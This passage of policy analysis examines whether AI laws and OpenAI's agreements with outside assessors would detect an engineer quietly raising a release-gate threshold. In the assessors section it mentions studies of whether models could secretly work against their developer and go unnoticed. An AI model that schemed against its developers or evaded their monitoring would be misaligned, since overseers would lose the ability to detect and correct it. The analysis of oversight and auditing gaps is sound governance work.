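California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

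Changing a number in a configuration file would usually fall outside that duty, because the file is not the framework. But if the framework sets a limit of 2% and the gate applies 5%, the company is not following its own framework and risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework commits the company only to "rigorous evaluation", the same edit may not violate it. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to keep numbers out of the published text, which makes their thresholds harder for outsiders to check.

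SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. A company could unknowingly make such a statement by announcing that a model had met a standard that an engineer had quietly relaxed. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the company's defense might depend on whether it had sensible change control.

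SB 53 also has a narrow scope. It defines catastrophic risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a gate that tests for ordinary harmful requests might fall outside it. The legally relevant framework is also not always the company's best-known one. Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its Preparedness Framework. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, model evaluations are one source of evidence alongside literature reviews, market analyses and expert advice, so it would be hard to identify a change to a single threshold as a change to the framework.

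New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Those records would have shown changes to the test set or scoring rule, but not necessarily to the limit. Later amendments modeled the act on California's law, which focuses on the developer's published framework. Changing a limit from 2% to 5% would therefore probably violate the act only if it contradicted the framework or made a public statement false.

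Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit can cover a configuration file in a way that a publication duty can't, because the auditor can ask for the file and its history. Whether auditors do so will depend on what they have to test. If they test only whether the company followed its published framework, and the framework has no rule for changing limits, the edit to 5% could pass. If they also test the controls behind the company's evaluations, the audit would cover the edit. Even then, a yearly audit would often come after the release.

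The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to have a framework with measurable risk tiers. Each time they update the framework, they must explain how and why in a changelog and send a copy to the EU's AI Office. Changing a number in a configuration file would not count as updating the framework unless it altered one of those tiers.

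Two other parts of the code are more relevant to the gate. Signatories must regularly assess whether they have adhered to their framework, and they must make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company assesses and reduces risk. A head of internal audit is the code's example of who might do this. A person in that job could reasonably treat an unexplained threshold change from 2% to 5% as a failure of the risk process, although the code contains no instruction to look for such changes.

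In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would go further and include testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Such rules could cover gate configuration if they gave evaluators access to its history. That access currently depends on agreements between companies and their evaluators.

### What outside assessors can see

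OpenAI signed four such agreements on November 16, 2026, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Depending on the assessment, the four organizations receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes source code, evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI connected the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that it and other companies signed in September.

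An assessor would need source code, evaluation data and the history of every limit to examine a release gate. The list doesn't mention that history.

None of the four assessments has change control as its subject. thezvi gives the terms in detail:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice.
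- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's work comes closest to addressing the release gate, because gaps in coverage are one way to loosen it. The two sides also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how evaluation results affect release decisions.

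The agreements drew criticism because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to thezvi, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. The same source says none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Nathan Calvin, another critic, thought METR's task was very narrow but the agreements were a reasonable first step.

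Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which employees they interview. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Apollo's own announcement confirms that OpenAI selects the interviewees. If someone had loosened a threshold, that selection could decide the outcome of the assessment. An assessor would most want to question the engineer who made the edit and the colleague who approved it, but managers who didn't know about the edit would have no reason to put them forward.

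Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned that a limit had been raised before a release, for example, Apollo would need the file's history to establish this independently. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

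Some of these limits legitimately protect source code and unreleased models from theft. But OpenAI could give all four assessors the full history of its gate configuration without exposing any model weights. Comparing the thresholds in force at each release would take a small part of even Transluce's six weeks.
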